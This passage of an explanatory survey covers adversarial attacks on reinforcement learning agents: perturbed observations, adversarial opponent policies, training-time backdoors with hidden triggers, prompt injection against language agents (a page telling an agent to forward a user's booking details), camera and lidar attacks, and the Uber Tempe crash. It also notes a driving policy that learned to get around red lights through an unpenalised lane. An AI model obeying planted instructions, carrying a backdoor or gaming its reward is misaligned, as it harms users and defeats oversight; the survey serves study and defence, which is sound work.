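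KataGo has since switched to transformers. According to its training site, the first release to support them came out on 29 July 2026, and they joined the main training run on 25 August. The site describes them as stronger than all earlier models, and a transformer now has the highest reliable rating. But those ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which do not measure resistance to a trained adversary. The latest official network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and the transformer they tested was their own. It is therefore uncertain how well the 2026 networks would withstand a new attack. In the undated interview with Go Magic, Wu says the underlying research problem is "still unsolved".

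## How altered observations mislead a trained policy

KataGo received a correct description of every board it misjudged. An agent that relies on a camera or a microphone can also fail because the description it receives is wrong, and someone may have made it wrong on purpose. In an observation attack, an adversary changes what the agent observes and leaves the true state as it is. The argument that neural perception makes agents easier to attack in this way has four premises:

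- The policy acts on an estimate of the state, not on the state itself.
- The estimate depends on input that other people can influence.
- Small changes to the input can move the estimate a long way.
- A wrong action changes the next state, so errors can build up over time.

Most of this applies equally to machines without neural networks. A thermostat acts on a thermometer reading, which anyone can raise by holding a lighter near the sensor. Errors can build up in any machine that acts repeatedly, although feedback can correct them. A car that misjudges its position in the lane once can steer back a moment later. The build-up matters most when the adversary keeps altering the input or when a single bad action is irreversible.

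How far a small change in the observation can move the estimate depends most on whether a neural network processes it. If a thermometer reads one degree too high, the estimate is off by one degree, but a network that processes images combines the effects of thousands of numbers. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration by attacking game-playing networks. Their input was four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1. Suppose for simplicity that the output is a weighted sum of these values, with weights of equal size but different signs. Changing every value by 0.001 in the direction that raises the sum has about the same effect as turning 28 pixels with positive weights from black to white. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the typical effect is 168 times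 smaller.

Huang and colleagues explain that real networks, though not weighted sums, often behave like one over surprisingly large ranges of input. The same calculation would apply to a linear controller with 28,224 inputs, so the weakness comes from the number of inputs as much as from the network. But networks made it practical to control a machine from so many raw inputs.

### Two false sounds

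An attacker can mislead an agent even when there is no neural network to exploit, as the tiger problem shows. Suppose the tiger is behind the left door and the attacker replaces the first two sounds the agent hears with growls from the right. By Bayes' rule, the agent becomes 97% sure that the tiger is on the right. It then opens the left door, expecting an average reward of 6.7, and receives −100.

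If this happens in every round, the agent earns −102 per round, including the cost of listening. It would earn about +4 without the attack, and −45 if it ignored the sounds and guessed. The agent's arithmetic is correct, but its sensor model wrongly assumes that wrong sounds are independent errors that happen 15% of the time. Two in a row are very unlikely under that assumption, but an attacker can produce them at will.

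If the attacker falsifies only the first sound and the agent waits for its usual lead of two, the chance that the agent opens the tiger's door rises from 3% to about 18%.

The agent could include the attacker in its model. Suppose it knows that in one round out of ten, someone replaces every sound with one from the wrong side. After two growls from the right, it is only 84% sure that the tiger is on the right, which is too uncertain to justify opening a door as its last action. More growls from the right don't help, because the attacker would also produce them if the tiger were on the left, and after four the agent is only 82% sure.

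This defence works only against an attacker who follows the rule. Under the agent's new model, a single growl from the other side proves that nobody is interfering. An attacker who knows this can let one genuine sound through and falsify the rest.

### Showing the agent a nearby false state

A POMDP cannot represent an attacker who adapts in this way, because its observation function Z(o|s) fixes the probability of each observation in advance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, therefore defined the state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP a set B(s) for each state s, which contains the false states that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. Each step then goes as follows:

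1. The environment is in state s.
2. The adversary picks a state ν(s) from B(s) and shows it to the agent.
3. The agent takes action a with probability π(a|ν(s)), as if ν(s) were the true state.
4. The next state and the reward depend on the action and the true state s.

B(s) normally contains only states close to s, because the problem would be trivial if the adversary could show the agent anything. In one of the paper's illustrations, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong satellite position and drives into a wall, although nothing in its environment has been altered.

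A policy that is optimal in the ordinary MDP can fail completely in the SA-MDP. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in which the adversary swaps the observations of two states and disguises the third. The optimal policy then earns nothing, while a policy that picks actions at random still earns some reward because its choices don't depend on what it observes. Randomness also helped the agent without memory in the corridor of look-alike squares. Zhang and colleagues also prove that there may be no policy using only the current observation that is best in every state, because protecting the agent in one state can reduce its reward in another.

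Their main bound concerns how much a given policy can lose. Let D be the largest difference, in total variation distance, between the policy's action probabilities in a true state and in any false state that the adversary could show instead. Total variation distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Then the loss in value from any starting state is at most

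2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max D

where R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. A policy that hardly changes its behaviour between neighbouring states is therefore safe, which is the basis for one family of defences.

The factor 1/(1 − γ)² accounts for errors that build up over time, but it makes the guarantee weak. With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 19,800 R_max D. No policy can lose more than 200 R_max in total, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 1%. For a deterministic policy, D is either 0 or 1, so the bound is useless if the adversary can change the action in even one state.

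### Why attacking a fixed policy is a reinforcement learning problem

An adversary who wants to do as much harm as possible has to think ahead. The false state that causes the worst action now may not be the one that leads the agent into the worst situation ten steps later. If the agent's policy is frozen, the adversary's problem is itself an MDP:

- Its state is the true state s.
- Its action is the choice of a false state ŝ from B(s).
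- Its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.
- Its next state is s' with probability Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s'|s, a), which averages over the actions that the agent might take after seeing ŝ.

The agent has become part of the environment. An MDP of this kind has an optimal policy, so a strongest attack exists, and standard reinforcement learning can search for it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this for four simulated robots in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The table shows the average reward over 50 episodes for two of them, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah. Every attack could alter each measurement by the same maximum amount.

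| Change to the observations | Ant | HalfCheetah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| Random noise | 5,261 | 5,486 |
| Largest immediate change in action | 1,759 | 1,836 |
| Learned attacker | −872 | −660 |

The robots earn reward for moving forward. Older attacks could make them stop, while the learned attacker made them move backwards. Tested only with random noise, Ant would have seemed nearly immune.

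The learned attacker doesn't require access to the policy network's internals, but it does require many runs of the agent and access to the true state and reward. If the agent has a memory, the attacker's state must also include the memory's contents, which may be harder to obtain.

The researchers also attacked an agent that had no neural network and used a table to cross a small grid with a goal and several traps. The adversary could report the agent's position as one of the neighbouring squares. Without interference, the agent always reached the goal, but the best adversary made it step into a trap repeatedly. Part of the weakness therefore lies in the policy, which is optimal only when the reported position is correct. This toy problem shows that the weakness can exist without a neural network, but not how common it is in conventional control systems.

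Against that adversary, a POMDP planner found a policy with eight memory states that earned almost the full reward on the grid. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the adversary's rule is fixed and known, the agent faces a POMDP in which the false positions are unreliable observations. The adversary has an easier problem, because attacking a fixed agent only requires solving an MDP.

### Four routes to a trained policy

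Attackers can change the data between the sensor and the policy, but they can also act in the environment, tamper with training, or leave content where the agent will read it.

| Route | What the attacker changes | Is the observation false? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered inputs | the data that reach the policy | yes |
| Adversarial policy | the attacker's own actions in a shared environment | no |
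| Backdoor | the training process, and later a trigger that the agent observes | depends on the trigger |
| Misleading content | text or images that the agent reads | no, the content is really there |

### Altered inputs

Huang and colleagues tested agents trained with three algorithms on four Atari games. In many cases, changing each brightness value by no more than 0.001 at least halved the score. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving the altered image would have rounded the changes away and restored the original. The attack therefore requires access to the numbers inside the system after the image has been captured.

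Larger changes to a few pixels did even more damage. In Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the most effective such change was to draw a fake ball below the real one.

These attackers knew the whole network. In further tests, they instead computed the changes on a network they had trained themselves for the same game. This was less effective, especially when the two networks came from different training algorithms, but it still lowered scores significantly in most games. Keeping a network secret is therefore only a partial defence if the attacker can train a similar one. Zhang and colleagues later made a Pong agent that had won every game 21–0 lose every game 0–21, using full access to its network and changes of at most one brightness step.

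Agents with world models are also vulnerable. A false image can distort such an agent's internal summary of the situation, and with it everything the agent predicts from that summary. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies an agent called DreamerV3, presents a program that automatically searches for effective attacks. The program starts from settings that worked on similar tasks and adjusts them after each trial. It chooses among methods that require different kinds of access, and the one it picked most often for Atari games uses the gradients of the agent's network.

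Across 26 Atari games, attacks with settings chosen by the search reduced normalised reward by an average of 1.034, compared with 0.446 for attacks with random settings. On 20 simulated control tasks, the average reductions were 0.682 and 0.352. Guo and colleagues conclude that poorly tuned attacks make world-model agents look more robust than they are. But the search also chose how large the changes to the image could be, so some of its advantage over random settings may come from larger changes. The attack can also alter every image in an episode, so the results don't show how long a single false image would affect the agent's memory.

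Safety training does not necessarily protect a policy from altered observations. Safety-constrained agents learn to earn reward while keeping a separate measure of unsafe behavior, such as the number of steps spent speeding, below a limit. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked such controllers without seeing their networks or testing inputs on them. The attacker used 20 recordings of safe runs and a simulator for the same task to learn which situations the safe runs avoided and to train a stand-in for the controller. During the attack, it could read and alter the controller's observations.

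In a driving simulator, the average number of steps above the speed limit rose from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode, while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. With a simulated drone, the safety cost rose from 0 to about 256 in episodes of at most 300 steps. An operator who monitors only the reward could miss such an attack. Recordings of other safe controllers for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the controller under attack. However, in 3 of the 15 combinations of task and attack strength, random noise did at least as much harm as the attack.

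Fan and colleagues also tested the attack on a small real robot driving around an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, in none of 5 with random noise of the same size, and in none of 20 without interference. Five runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect of noise, but noise of twice the size also caused no exits in nine runs. The attack changed the 130 numbers that the policy received, most of them a compressed version of the image, rather than the scene in front of the camera. An attacker would therefore first have to break into the robot's software.

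An attacker may need to deceive only some of the agents in a team. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assume an attacker who sees the global state, knows the agents' algorithms and can alter the observations of a few agents. The other agents may compensate for a deceived teammate, so the attacker plans for the strongest such response. Zhu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the added safety cost that grows with the square of the number of deceived agents but only in proportion to the size of the changes. The actual damage may grow more slowly than this limit.

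### Opponents that confuse by how they move

Many attackers cannot directly alter the agent's input. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) points out that other drivers can influence what a car's camera sees, but they can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Adversarial policies, like the ones that beat KataGo, work within this limit and leave the agent's observations accurate.

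In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed this in contests between simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a second humanoid tries to block it. Both receive exact measurements of their own joints and the opponent's position, instead of a camera image that they could misread. The runner had trained through self-play for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers then froze its policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. They could watch how the runner acted but had no other access to its network. Because the runner's policy was fixed, the blocker again faced an ordinary MDP.

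The new blocker won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for the normal one. The new blocker fell to the ground and lay in contorted positions. It never stood up or touched the runner, but the runner fell over anyway.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker by fixing its position in the runner's observations at a typical starting value. The runner then beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games. Against the normal blocker, hiding the opponent made the runner worse, raising the blocker's share of wins from 47% to 78%. The runner could still run, and the adversary had won only by affecting what the runner observed.

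In theory, extra information never lowers the expected reward of an agent that reasons correctly from a correct model. The runner fell short of this standard and did better without information that an adversary was using against it. Likewise, the agent in the tiger problem would do better to guess than to listen to an attacker's loudspeaker.

Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the adversary's success against the runner. Blockers that moved at random or lay still must also have been rare in the runner's training, yet they won fewer than 1% of games against it. In a penalty shoot-out, however, such opponents won 30 to 50% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour may explain part of the result there.

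The attack also has limits. In a sumo contest between humanoids, where lying down means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games, but the adversary did worse than a normal opponent against the other two. The attack had little success in the same contest between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that agents are easier to confuse when the opponent controls more of their input. The opponent controlled 24 input numbers in the humanoid contest and 15 in the four-legged one. But four-legged robots are also more stable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

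Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary then won at least as often as the first had, by lying down and tripping the runner. The later attacks on KataGo followed a similar pattern. In those attacks, however, a ring of stones actually captures the program's group, whereas the contorted blocker affected the runner only through the runner's observations.

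### Backdoors planted in training

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the agent observes a chosen trigger. An attacker plants one by interfering with training so that the agent learns the normal task and also learns to take a particular action whenever it observes the trigger.

Earlier backdoor attacks gave the agent a fixed bonus for taking the attacker's chosen action when the trigger was present, and a fixed penalty for taking any other. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, NeurIPS 2024) proves that this scheme can fail in two ways. If another action leads to large enough rewards later, the agent will forgo the bonus. And if the trigger appears more often along a slow route, the agent may take that route to collect more bonuses, which spoils its normal behaviour.

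Their method adjusts the rewards after each episode, when the attacker can see how much reward the agent went on to collect. The adjustment cancels the later consequences of any action the agent takes when it sees the trigger, so only the action itself matters there. It also leaves the value of all normal situations unchanged. In theory, a policy that is optimal under the altered rewards is also optimal for the original task, and it always takes the attacker's target action when it sees the trigger.

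Rathbun and colleagues tested this on six tasks, including two simulated driving tasks, a car-racing game and bitcoin trading. The agents took the attacker's chosen action essentially 100% of the time when the trigger was present, and otherwise earned at least 96.5% as much as agents without a backdoor. On a motorway-merging task, restricted versions of two earlier attacks succeeded 57% and 0.2% of the time. The new attack altered fewer than 0.05% of the training observations. These success rates measure how often the trigger produces the chosen action and don't measure how much harm that action causes.

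The attacker must control the training process, for instance by breaking into the server or by being the company that trains the agent. The attacker must also be able to show the agent the trigger later. If the trigger is a pattern that never occurs naturally, the attacker may need access to the data as it passes from the sensor to the network.

*Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) removes that last requirement by using triggers that can occur in the ordinary environment. In one task, an agent crosses a grid with ten squares of lava in random places. The backdoor is meant to make the agent walk into the lava when it sees five lava squares in the shape of a cross. The backdoored agents reached the goal in 100% of normal episodes and walked into the lava in 93% of episodes with the trigger. Clean agents walked into the lava in 23 to 25% of episodes with the trigger.

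In another task, similar to the T-maze, the agent has to remember an object, walk down a corridor and pick the matching object at the end. The walls have random colours, and one particular pattern on nine squares triggers a backdoor that makes the agent pick the wrong object. The backdoor worked every time. With six colours, there are about 10 million possible patterns, so a million random tests would have only a 9% chance of finding the trigger.

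These figures overstate how reliably such backdoors can be planted, because Ashcraft and colleagues reported only networks that had learned both behaviours well. For the colour task, they selected networks that scored 100%. In the lava task, most training runs across all the settings they tried failed to reach the required performance. Agents also tended to react to colour patterns that resembled the trigger, until the researchers trained them on near matches. But an attacker who controls training can also train on near matches and discard failed runs.

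### Content that acts as an instruction

Some agents use a language model as their policy to browse websites, read email or operate software. Developers may train them with reinforcement learning to do these tasks better. Their observations are largely text that other people wrote or screenshots of interfaces that other people designed.

Conventional software tries to keep data separate from instructions, so that a program does not treat the contents of a document as commands. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that this separation breaks down in language agents because the user's request, the agent's internal reasoning and the contents of a web page are all in natural language. Suppose an agent is comparing hotel prices, and one page contains an instruction to forward the user's booking details to another address. Even though the agent reads the instruction correctly,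 it may mistake it for a request from its user and carry it out with whatever tools it has.

The attacker only needs to place text on a web page, in an email, in a database record or in a message from another agent. Unlike the changes in a pixel attack, this text need not be small or invisible, because the web pages an agent reads normally contain text from strangers. Agents that read images could be vulnerable in the same way if they act on text in a picture.

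Mostafavi's argument is based on how these agents are built, not on a measured failure rate, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments with games and robots. It also applies outside reinforcement learning, since any language model that receives requests and web pages through the same channel has to tell them apart. Reinforcement learning could make the problem better or worse. If the training pages never contain planted instructions, the agent gets no reward for learning to ignore them, but training with such pages could teach it to do so.

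Long tasks increase the risk, because one success may be enough for the attacker. If an agent reads 50 pages with planted instructions and has an independent 2% chance of following each, there is a 64% chance that it follows at least one. An instruction that the agent stores in its notes could do more damage, since the agent would read it again at every later step.

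## Perception failures in driving

A car can misread the road without anyone tampering with its sensors. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber's self-driving division was testing struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The road was dry, the street lights were on, and the system reported no sensor faults.

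The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a system that worked in stages:

- Sensing: cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, collected data.
- Detection: software picked out objects and classified each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".
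- Tracking: the system linked successive detections of the same object to work out its heading and speed.
- Prediction: it estimated where each object would go, based on its track and the usual goal of objects of that class.
- Planning: it chose how to steer and brake so that the car would stay clear of the predicted paths.

Each stage relies on the output of earlier ones, so a detection error can affect braking even if the planner works as designed.

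### How the system lost track of a pedestrian

The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). The system kept detecting her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stationary |
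| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's tracking history to predict its path. A single position gives no velocity, so the system repeatedly treated a walking person as a stationary object.

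When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the system made a different error. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, so it predicted that she would pass beside the car, although she was crossing towards it. Keeping the history would have helped, but might not have been enough given that assumption.

An agent that maintained a proper belief would have avoided the first error. It could have divided its probability among vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian while keeping the object's motion history, since that history remains valid when the object's class is uncertain.

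The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid a crash within Uber's braking limits, so the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

Those limits were 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for its rate of change. Stopping from 44 mph within them takes about 41 metres, a distance the car covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The system could therefore have recognised the danger as late as about 3.5 seconds after the first detection and still stopped in time.

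The sensors had detected the woman, so the state was not hidden, but the system misread it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The board named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors, and criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it.

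Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software. Uber reported that the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version included other changes, so this result doesn't show how much keeping an object's history contributed.

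### Where end-to-end networks differ

An end-to-end network turns sensor data into a driving plan without first producing a list of classified objects. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design with two parts. A perception backbone converts camera images into features, which are numbers whose meaning the network learns, and a planning head converts the features into a path.

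Such a network can plan without first classifying an object as a "vehicle" or a "bicycle", so a change of label can't erase the object's track. But its features can still change abruptly between similar images, and a network that receives only the latest images has no track at all. Errors are also harder to trace, because investigators can't read a sequence of classifications from the features as the NTSB did from Uber's records.

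The lessons from Tempe and from the sensor attacks below apply to any driving policy, whether or not it was trained with reinforcement learning, because they concern perception modules that any such policy would need. The self-play studies at the end of this section do use reinforcement learning, but most of them give the policy a ready-made list of objects.

### Attacks on cameras and lidar

Many of the observation attacks on games and simulated robots changed numbers inside the computer. Attackers can also change the light that reaches a sensor.

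A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side. The farther apart the point's positions in the two images, the closer the point is. Repeating patterns such as stripes make the match ambiguous, because one stripe looks much like the next. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used such patterns in *Illusion of Depth* to control the estimated distance of real obstacles. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

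The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving scenario in which researchers projected a pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem closer than it was. In a real-world driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the attack worked at up to 40 km/h.

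Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two conventional matching algorithms and three neural networks, and the University of Florida reports the same underlying problem in both kinds of system. Even without an attacker, an ordinary striped fence can cause the error.

A one-second delay in reacting to sudden obstacles, like Uber's, would keep a car from responding to a false obstacle that appears for only half a second, but it also delays the response to real ones. In Tempe, the delay used up most of the time left before the collision.

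Another attack exploits high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, in which a camera combines several exposures to show both bright and dark areas clearly. Many HDR cameras take these exposures one after another and rely on the lighting staying roughly constant between them. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, disrupted this with pulsed light. The effects differed greatly across the eight cameras they tested. Compared with steady light, the pulses made half of an iPhone 16 Pro's frames extremely dark but brightened the picture from a Raspberry Pi AI Camera.

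The driving test used a device running OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a parked car, with the light source three metres directly in front of the camera. The area around a traffic cone became much darker in 23 of the 100 frames compared, and its contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8%. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign instead appeared brighter, with glare nearby. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object was in the way, but it displayed neither during the attack.

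Domeke and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that object detection, planning or vehicle control failed, because they saw only the video and the display. The effect weakened with distance and in brighter surroundings. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness fell from about 61 units at two metres to 13 at eight. A car approaching a fixed light at 40 km/h would cover those six metres in about half a second, so a parked car is a much easier target.

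Other attacks require touching the car. At VehicleSec 2026, researchers from Munich presented an attack in which someone places tape over a lidar sensor or a camera. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, points out that both sensors can be reached from outside the car and that owners rarely check them. The attack is impractical against a moving car, but the tape can stay in place after the attacker leaves.

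### Do laboratory attacks work on commercial cars?

Most attacks on traffic-sign recognition have targeted academic neural networks. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the NDSS 2025 security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on four recent car models from best-selling US brands. They used stickers meant to stop a car from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. They had no access to the cars' networks, so they designed the stickers to fool publicly available ones and tested whether the stickers also fooled the cars' systems.

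Researchers tested 30 combinations of attack method, public network, car and sign, three times each. The attack worked every time in two combinations, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car model, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks transferred from one academic network to another.

The original code was not public, so the researchers had to recreate the attacks. Their versions did about as well as the originals or better on the networks the attacks were designed for, so errors in the recreated attacks probably don't explain the difference.

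The tests were run on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons and at 5 mph. Three failures are also weak evidence about any one combination, since an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. An attacker with access to the same car model could keep trying until something worked. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, published in 2019, had already reported consistently deceiving a commercial system in real driving conditions. Although attacks designed for one network seldom worked on these cars, the cars may still be vulnerable to attacks designed for them.

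### What memory and sensor fusion prevent

Three of the four cars in the traffic-sign study stored signs by location. After detecting a sign for one second, they still had it in memory a minute after the researchers hid it, and cleared it only after passing the place where it had been.

Remembering earlier detections makes it harder for an attacker to hide a sign from a car. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and a sticker prevents detection 90% of the time. The sign then stays hidden in 0.9^10, or 35%, of approaches. But the same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that doesn't exist, because a single detection is enough. If a fake sign has a 10% chance of fooling the car at each of the ten chances, it succeeds in 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, of approaches.

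When Wang and colleagues took this kind of memory into account, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from 50–90% to at most 6.6%. But memory can't fully explain why the attacks on commercial cars failed, because no attack worked on the one car without it, and the car that the stickers fooled had it.

Sensor fusion, which combines data from different kinds of sensor, can catch errors that affect only one of them. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only 0.01% of the time. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that fake lidar signals that had fooled lidar-only systems did not disrupt systems that also used a camera. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) reports that attacks on cameras alone had limited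 effect on vehicles with several kinds of sensor.

Two sensors' errors are no longer independent if an attacker makes false data from one agree with the other. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes an attack that keeps fake lidar signals consistent with the camera's view. The attack compromised both lidar-only and camera-lidar systems across six perception architectures.

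Fusion also can't replace information that only one sensor provides. Pulsed light aimed at a camera doesn't affect radar or lidar, so they may still detect a pedestrian, but they may be unable to tell whether a traffic light is red. Domeke and colleagues add that a system may keep using a corrupted camera image if nothing flags it as faulty. They did not test their attack on a car that combines several kinds of sensor.

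Uber's car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar. The radar estimated the woman's speed when it first detected her, but 0.4 seconds later the lidar detected her as a new object, with no history and no known velocity. The lidar didn't help because the software failed to connect its detection with the radar's.

### Self-play with perception left out

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking safety figure for a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the study bypasses most of these problems. The policy was trained at Apple on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving among copies of itself. Instead of camera images, it receives a list of nearby road users, with their sizes, positions, directions and speeds, along with map data and the state of the traffic lights.

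In a simulated test, the policy drove an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. For reference, the researchers cite about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States.

These figures are hard to compare. The simulated incidents probably include minor collisions that nobody would report to the police, which makes the policy look worse. But other test conditions favoured the policy. It controlled every road user, with settings that made all of them put safety first. The researchers had also reduced the random disturbances and let the policy act more often than in training. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that policies trained only by self-play can develop driving conventions that are incompatible with how people drive.

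The policy does face some uncertainty, because training adds noise and hides other drivers' goals, and some road users may be missing from the list. It also did well on benchmarks based on recordings of real traffic, where occlusions affected the lists and some traffic-light states were wrong. In one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

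Still, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that their work largely leaves out perception. Their figure of 17.5 years therefore doesn't account for errors such as repeatedly reclassifying a pedestrian or missing a cone in a darkened image. If such errors caused one crash every 100,000 kilometres in a real car, and the planner caused one every 3 million, the car would crash about every 97,000 kilometres. Making the planner ten times safer would raise this only to about 99,700.

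Accurate object lists don't guarantee good driving either. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) used a similar approach with much smaller networks and a map of Tartu, Estonia. On one set of routes in CARLA, its policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for the Apple policy. Both got their data on other road users directly from the simulator, so misread images can't explain the gap. One of the paper's policies had learned to get around some red lights by using the oncoming lane, where there was no penalty for crossing the stop line.

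In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) criticise training on object lists because it "assumes that perception is solved". They instead used reinforcement learning to train a policy on simulated camera views, in which walls or other vehicles could hide road users. After about 35 million kilometres of simulated driving, the policy drove nearly as well as one trained on object lists, and it had learned to slow down where its view ended. But the images were simple coloured shapes without textures or realistic lighting, so the training covers hidden states but doesn't show how often the network would misread a real photograph.

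Rowe and colleagues go on to use real images. They first train a teacher on object lists with reinforcement learning, then train a student network to imitate the teacher from simplified images, and finally adapt only the student's perception backbone to real images. As in the tiger problem, imitation is risky because the teacher may react to road users that don't appear in the student's images. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the best of these networks completed on average 50.1% of the length of its routes, about the same as a similar network trained on human driving. This is far from the Apple policy's 17.5 years of driving without an incident, although the benchmarks are too different for a direct comparison.

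## Training and certifying policies against altered observations

A classifier is robust at a particular image if no allowed alteration changes the predicted label. This standard does not transfer directly to a policy, because some of a policy's decisions matter much more than others. In Pong, a wrong move usually doesn't affect the score while the ball is flying away, but it loses the point when the ball is at the paddle. Researchers therefore measure a policy's robustness by its return over a whole run under the worst alterations that the threat model allows.

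For a fixed policy π, this worst-case value satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min_{ŝ in B(s)} Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ' p(s'|s, a) [R(s, a, s') + γṼ(s')]

where B(s) is again the set of false states that the adversary may show when the true state is s. With finitely many states, repeated sweeps find the exact value, much as in value iteration. For a robot controlled by a neural network, researchers can only try many attacks and report the lowest return they find, so the true worst case may be lower still.

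The percentage of return lost under attack can be misleading on its own, because an agent that never moves loses nothing. A robustness result should therefore also include the agent's return without an attack.

### Why no policy may be best everywhere

In an ordinary MDP, a single policy is optimal from every state. A three-state example by Zhang and colleagues shows why this can fail under attack. The agent can stay or move, and moving takes it from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. It receives a reward of 1 for moving in state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states at any time. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 100.

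| Policy | Worst-case value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best policy without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move 0, 1 or 2 times at random, then stay | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

A policy without memory can guarantee 100 from states 2 and 3 only if it stays no matter what it observes, because otherwise the adversary can show it an observation that makes it move. But such a policy also stays in state 1 and earns nothing there, while tossing a coin to decide whether to stay or move earns 50. So no policy without memory is best from all three states.

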